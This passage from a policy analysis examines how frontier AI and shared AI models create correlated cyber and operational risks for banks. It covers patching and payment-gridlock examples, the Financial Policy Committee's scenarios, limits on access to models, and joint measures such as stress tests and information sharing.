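Shared dependence can make a disaster far more likely without changing the average number of failures. Suppose each of 100 banks has a 1% chance of a serious agent failure in a given year. If the causes are unrelated, an average of one bank a year will have a failure, and the chance that ten or more will have one in the same year is less than one in ten million. If the only cause is a flaw in a model that all the banks share, the average is still one bank a year, but there is a 1% chance each year that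 all 100 will have a failure together.

Nagaraj and Lee prove a more general version of this for groups of agents built on one model. In their mathematical model, adding agents doesn't reduce the shared part of the risk. Attackers also have more reason to look for a flaw in a model that many firms use, because the reward grows with the number of users while the cost of finding the flaw may stay the same. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that authorities should limit dependence on any single model before problems occur. Their numbers are illustrative, so regulators can't use them to determine how much concentration is too much.

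Concentration has benefits too. A large cloud provider may have better security than 20 small ones, and it can repair a flaw once for all its customers. A bank that runs agents on two different models has to test both, and attackers may find one easier to manipulate than the other. Variety probably matters most for backups and stand-in services, which are of little use if they fail along with the main system.

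### When sensible defences add up to harm

Faster patching could disrupt many firms at once. The FPC judged in June that it could become a source of "systemic operational risk" because it might cause errors and outages. The volume of repairs can rise suddenly. Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, about 20 times its normal rate, according to the July edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026).

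Suppose ten banks use the same payment software, and a new security patch has a 1% chance of stopping payments at every bank that installs it. If all ten install it on the same night, there is a 1% chance that payments stop at all of them at once. If one bank installs it first, the others can see whether the patch stops payments there, but they remain exposed for longer to the flaw it fixes. An attacker could use that time to build an exploit from the patch.

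Stopping payments as a precaution can also hurt banks that have no technical problem. Suppose ten banks pay one another through accounts at the central bank. Each pays £50 million a day to each of the other nine, so it sends and receives £450 million. Each starts the day with only £100 million in spare cash, because it expects incoming payments to fund most of its outgoing ones.

One morning, the banks receive a warning about a flaw in the software that some of them use to send payments. Those banks stop sending, but their accounts continue to receive money from everyone else:

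| Banks that stop sending | Net loss to each remaining bank | Shortfall after spare cash | Total payments delayed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £50 million | None | None |
| 2 | £100 million | None | None |
| 3 | £150 million | £50 million | £350 million |
| 4 | £200 million | £100 million | £600 million |

When three banks stop, the other seven can no longer make all their payments, even though their own systems still work. The delays could be longer than those in the table, because banks that are short of cash may also hold back payments to one another. The central bank could lend the seven banks money to get through the day. The seven could also stop paying the three that have stopped, but then those three banks' customers wouldn't receive their money.

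Any one of the three banks could have rehearsed the same precaution alone and found that it did no harm. The rule for acting on an alarm, *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*), also misses the effects on other banks if a bank counts only its own costs. *C* then leaves out the payments that other banks cannot make, so the bank may stop too readily. *L* leaves out the harm to other banks from an attack that spreads, so the bank may also stop too late. Banks therefore need to agree some of these decisions in advance with each other and with the central bank.

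Suspending agents could have a similar effect. If someone published a prompt injection that worked on a widely used model, many banks might suspend their agents on the same day. Each might plan to process urgent invoices by hand, but several could be relying on the same agency for temporary staff, and their technology suppliers might not be able to help every client at once.

Agents can also cause trouble together even when each is working as intended. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports the FPC's concern that agents responding to similar information could move deposits and investments faster than firms and regulators can react. For example, thousands of customers' agents might read the same worrying news about a bank and move their owners' savings within minutes. The bank could run out of cash even though each agent had done what its owner asked.

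The committee thinks firms have so far made limited use of agents in systemically important functions. In a survey the Bank and the FCA published in October, 46% of the firms that completed the full questionnaire had agents that could act within set restrictions, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The Bank is studying the problem through Project Logos, in which AI agents manage investments in a simulated market.

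### Three scenarios from the Financial Policy Committee

In July the FPC described three ways frontier AI's effect on financial stability could develop. It considered how much better the models become at attacks, how quickly attackers get access to them, and how quickly firms improve their defences.

| Scenario | Attackers | Defenders | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best case | Models don't gain attack skills rapidly, and those skills don't spread quickly | Major firms, key suppliers and important open-source projects keep up | Constant patching and dependence on a few AI developers |
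| Alternative | Models improve but still can't carry out reliable, fully autonomous attacks on well-defended targets at scale | Large firms adapt, but others lag behind | Disruption that spreads through shared suppliers or other sectors, such as telecoms |
| Worst case | Models improve rapidly, and attackers get them through leaks or open-weight releases | Firms fall behind, and known flaws accumulate | A cyber event across the whole system |

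Firms have to patch much more in all three scenarios. Even in the best case, the money and staff would have to come from other work.

The alternative scenario could happen without a successful attack on any bank. A supplier might shut down its service as a precaution, or several banks might struggle to patch and restore connected systems at the same time. In the worst case, firms might have to install patches before testing them properly, and disruption could spread through payments, trading, clearing and settlement. People might lose confidence in the financial system if nobody could tell how far the damage went.

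The scenarios are indicative, but later events make the best case harder to believe. The open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro has matched Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks, and the FCA found in September that AI was discovering flaws faster than firms could respond. Whether the alternative or the worst case is closer to reality depends largely on how quickly firms repair known flaws. No authority has published a sector-wide measure of that speed.

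By 26 November, the FPC had become more worried, judging in the Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that cyber and operational risks were becoming a more prominent threat to financial stability. It pointed to more sophisticated agents, better open-weight models and recent failures to control agents. It also said these developments were connecting financial firms more deeply through common technologies and providers.

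In research by the Bank and the FCA, 88% of responding firms expected frontier AI's cyber capabilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks over the next two years, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026).

### The warning to the G20

Bailey made a similar argument to the G20 in August as chair of the Financial Stability Board. *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes his warning that frontier AI could change the "speed, scale and economics" of cyber risk. He feared this could undermine confidence across the system, particularly because financial firms rely on a small number of technology providers.

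When Bailey's letter called cyber risk the "most immediate concern", he was probably ranking it above AI's other dangers. Seers reported for Reuters that he meant the most immediate concern for the global financial system. But the press release from the Financial Stability Board (2026) uses the phrase straight after introducing frontier AI, which is one of several subjects it covers, along with war in the Middle East, government debt and borrowing by investors. The July *Financial Stability Report* likewise calls cyber risk the most immediate concern "from rapidly advancing frontier AI".

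He asked governments to prioritize the safe and responsible release of models, and asked firms to be able to restore critical systems from bare machines. According to Seers, he also wrote that many countries have no system for managing the deployment of advanced models. A bank can prepare for recovery, but it can't control when a developer releases a model.

### Who can use the strongest models?

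Restricting the release of a capable AI model leaves some firms better defended than others. When Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find flaws in a common operating system, every bank that installed the repairs benefited. But the partners' work did not fix code that other banks had written themselves or settings they had chosen badly. To find those weaknesses, a bank needs a capable model of its own or a supplier that has one.

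The FPC notes that small firms may have simpler systems because they buy more of their software. But they also have fewer specialists and less money for installing suppliers' fixes quickly. Giving a small firm a powerful model might only add to its backlog of fixes, since repair is often the bottleneck. The FPC suggests that shared defensive tools could help more. It welcomed work by the British intelligence agency GCHQ on a national system that would use AI to defend against attacks at machine speed.

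Firms that use AI models developed abroad also risk a foreign government cutting off their access. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreign nationals living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy.

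The order withdrawing the models came on 12 June, and they returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Nearly three weeks is a long time for a bank that is relying on a model to check urgent repairs. The withdrawal was a failure of a shared dependency, because one order removed the same defensive tool from every user at once, including American firms.

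There is still a good case for restricting access. A model that finds flaws for a bank can also find them for a criminal, and safeguards against misuse don't always work. Every additional user also creates another opportunity to steal an account or abuse trusted access. Extending access to thousands of small banks could therefore help attackers as well as defenders. Bailey told the Treasury Committee that some restriction was an important part of managing the risks.

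The FPC expects restrictions to delay misuse but not prevent it indefinitely. It pointed out that open-weight models could become dangerous before they fully match closed ones, because they are cheaper to run.

How useful it is to restrict access to a model depends on how far the model is ahead of what attackers can already download. Since Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, restricting a model with similar skills has done less to hold attackers back, but it still excludes many defenders. The case for restricting a model that is well ahead remains stronger, but delaying attackers helps only if software makers and firms fix flaws in the meantime.

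Building a national frontier model isn't realistic for most countries. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of training the leading models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, and that two countries control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI. They instead recommend combining measures such as negotiated guarantees of access, regional cooperation and open-weight models that a country can run on its own computers.

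Open-weight models protect a bank from suddenly losing access because it can keep its own copy. But many of the best come from Chinese companies, and Woodward and Rogoyski warn that relying on open-weight models is more politically exposed than people assume. For example, a government might tell banks to stop using the Chinese ones. A bank could reduce its exposure to both risks by testing its defensive tools with at least two models from different countries. It can also improve its permission boundaries and containment without owning a frontier model.

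### What collective measures have produced so far

Britain has started testing many firms and authorities together. In October, the industry group CMORG simulated disruption at a global cloud provider. The Bank of England scheduled an exercise for December in which authorities would coordinate responses to several simultaneous incidents involving frontier AI. The Bank's 2027 Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test will include a frontier AI scenario for financial institutions. Business Quarter, which describes these exercises, reports no findings from the October simulation.

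Such tests can reveal problems that a single bank's drill would miss. If three of the ten banks in the payment example said they would stop sending payments after the same warning, the Bank could foresee the cash shortage. A good test would also record which suppliers the banks all planned to call for help. But models could improve considerably before the 2027 test, so its scenario may need updating shortly before it begins.

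Rules for critical third parties apply directly to suppliers. In Britain, the Treasury can designate a provider whose failure could threaten financial stability, and financial regulators can then oversee the services it provides to firms. On 9 July, Bailey expected the first announcements within days. The EU has a similar power under DORA. Both approaches work best for large, well-known providers, and Bailey acknowledged that some important ones may fall below the British threshold. Login 1 might be one of them.

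On 28 July, Singapore's financial regulator, MAS, and the Association of Banks in Singapore (ABS) announced a taskforce whose members had been working together since May (MAS and ABS, 2026). The members include the country's three largest banks, its stock exchange and companies that run payment services. Including payment operators should help, because they can see problems that affect several banks at once.

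The taskforce plans to share experience, try out defensive AI tools and write guidance for financial institutions. Its announcement included no results, but a successful trial could spare smaller banks the cost of testing the same tools themselves.

Information sharing has produced more visible results. In July the Bank of England launched a forum for financial institutions with access to advanced models, together with regulators, the Treasury and the NCSC. Firms' discussions there informed the Bank's September article on building harnesses. CMORG's June guidance gave British firms common advice on faster repairs, and the Australian regulators published what they had learned from their roundtables.

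Sharing findings about flaws can save banks a lot of work. If ten banks each spend 20 hours confirming the same flaw in a common component, they spend 200 hours in total. If one bank confirms it and tells the other nine, they can have up to 180 more hours for repairs between them, though each still has to check whether the flaw affects its own systems.

Details of an unpatched flaw are more likely to leak as more firms receive them. A forum could first tell every firm which component is affected and how to protect it, and share the technical details only with those who need them to build or test the patch. A small bank without access to advanced models could then disconnect the vulnerable component on the same day as a large bank.
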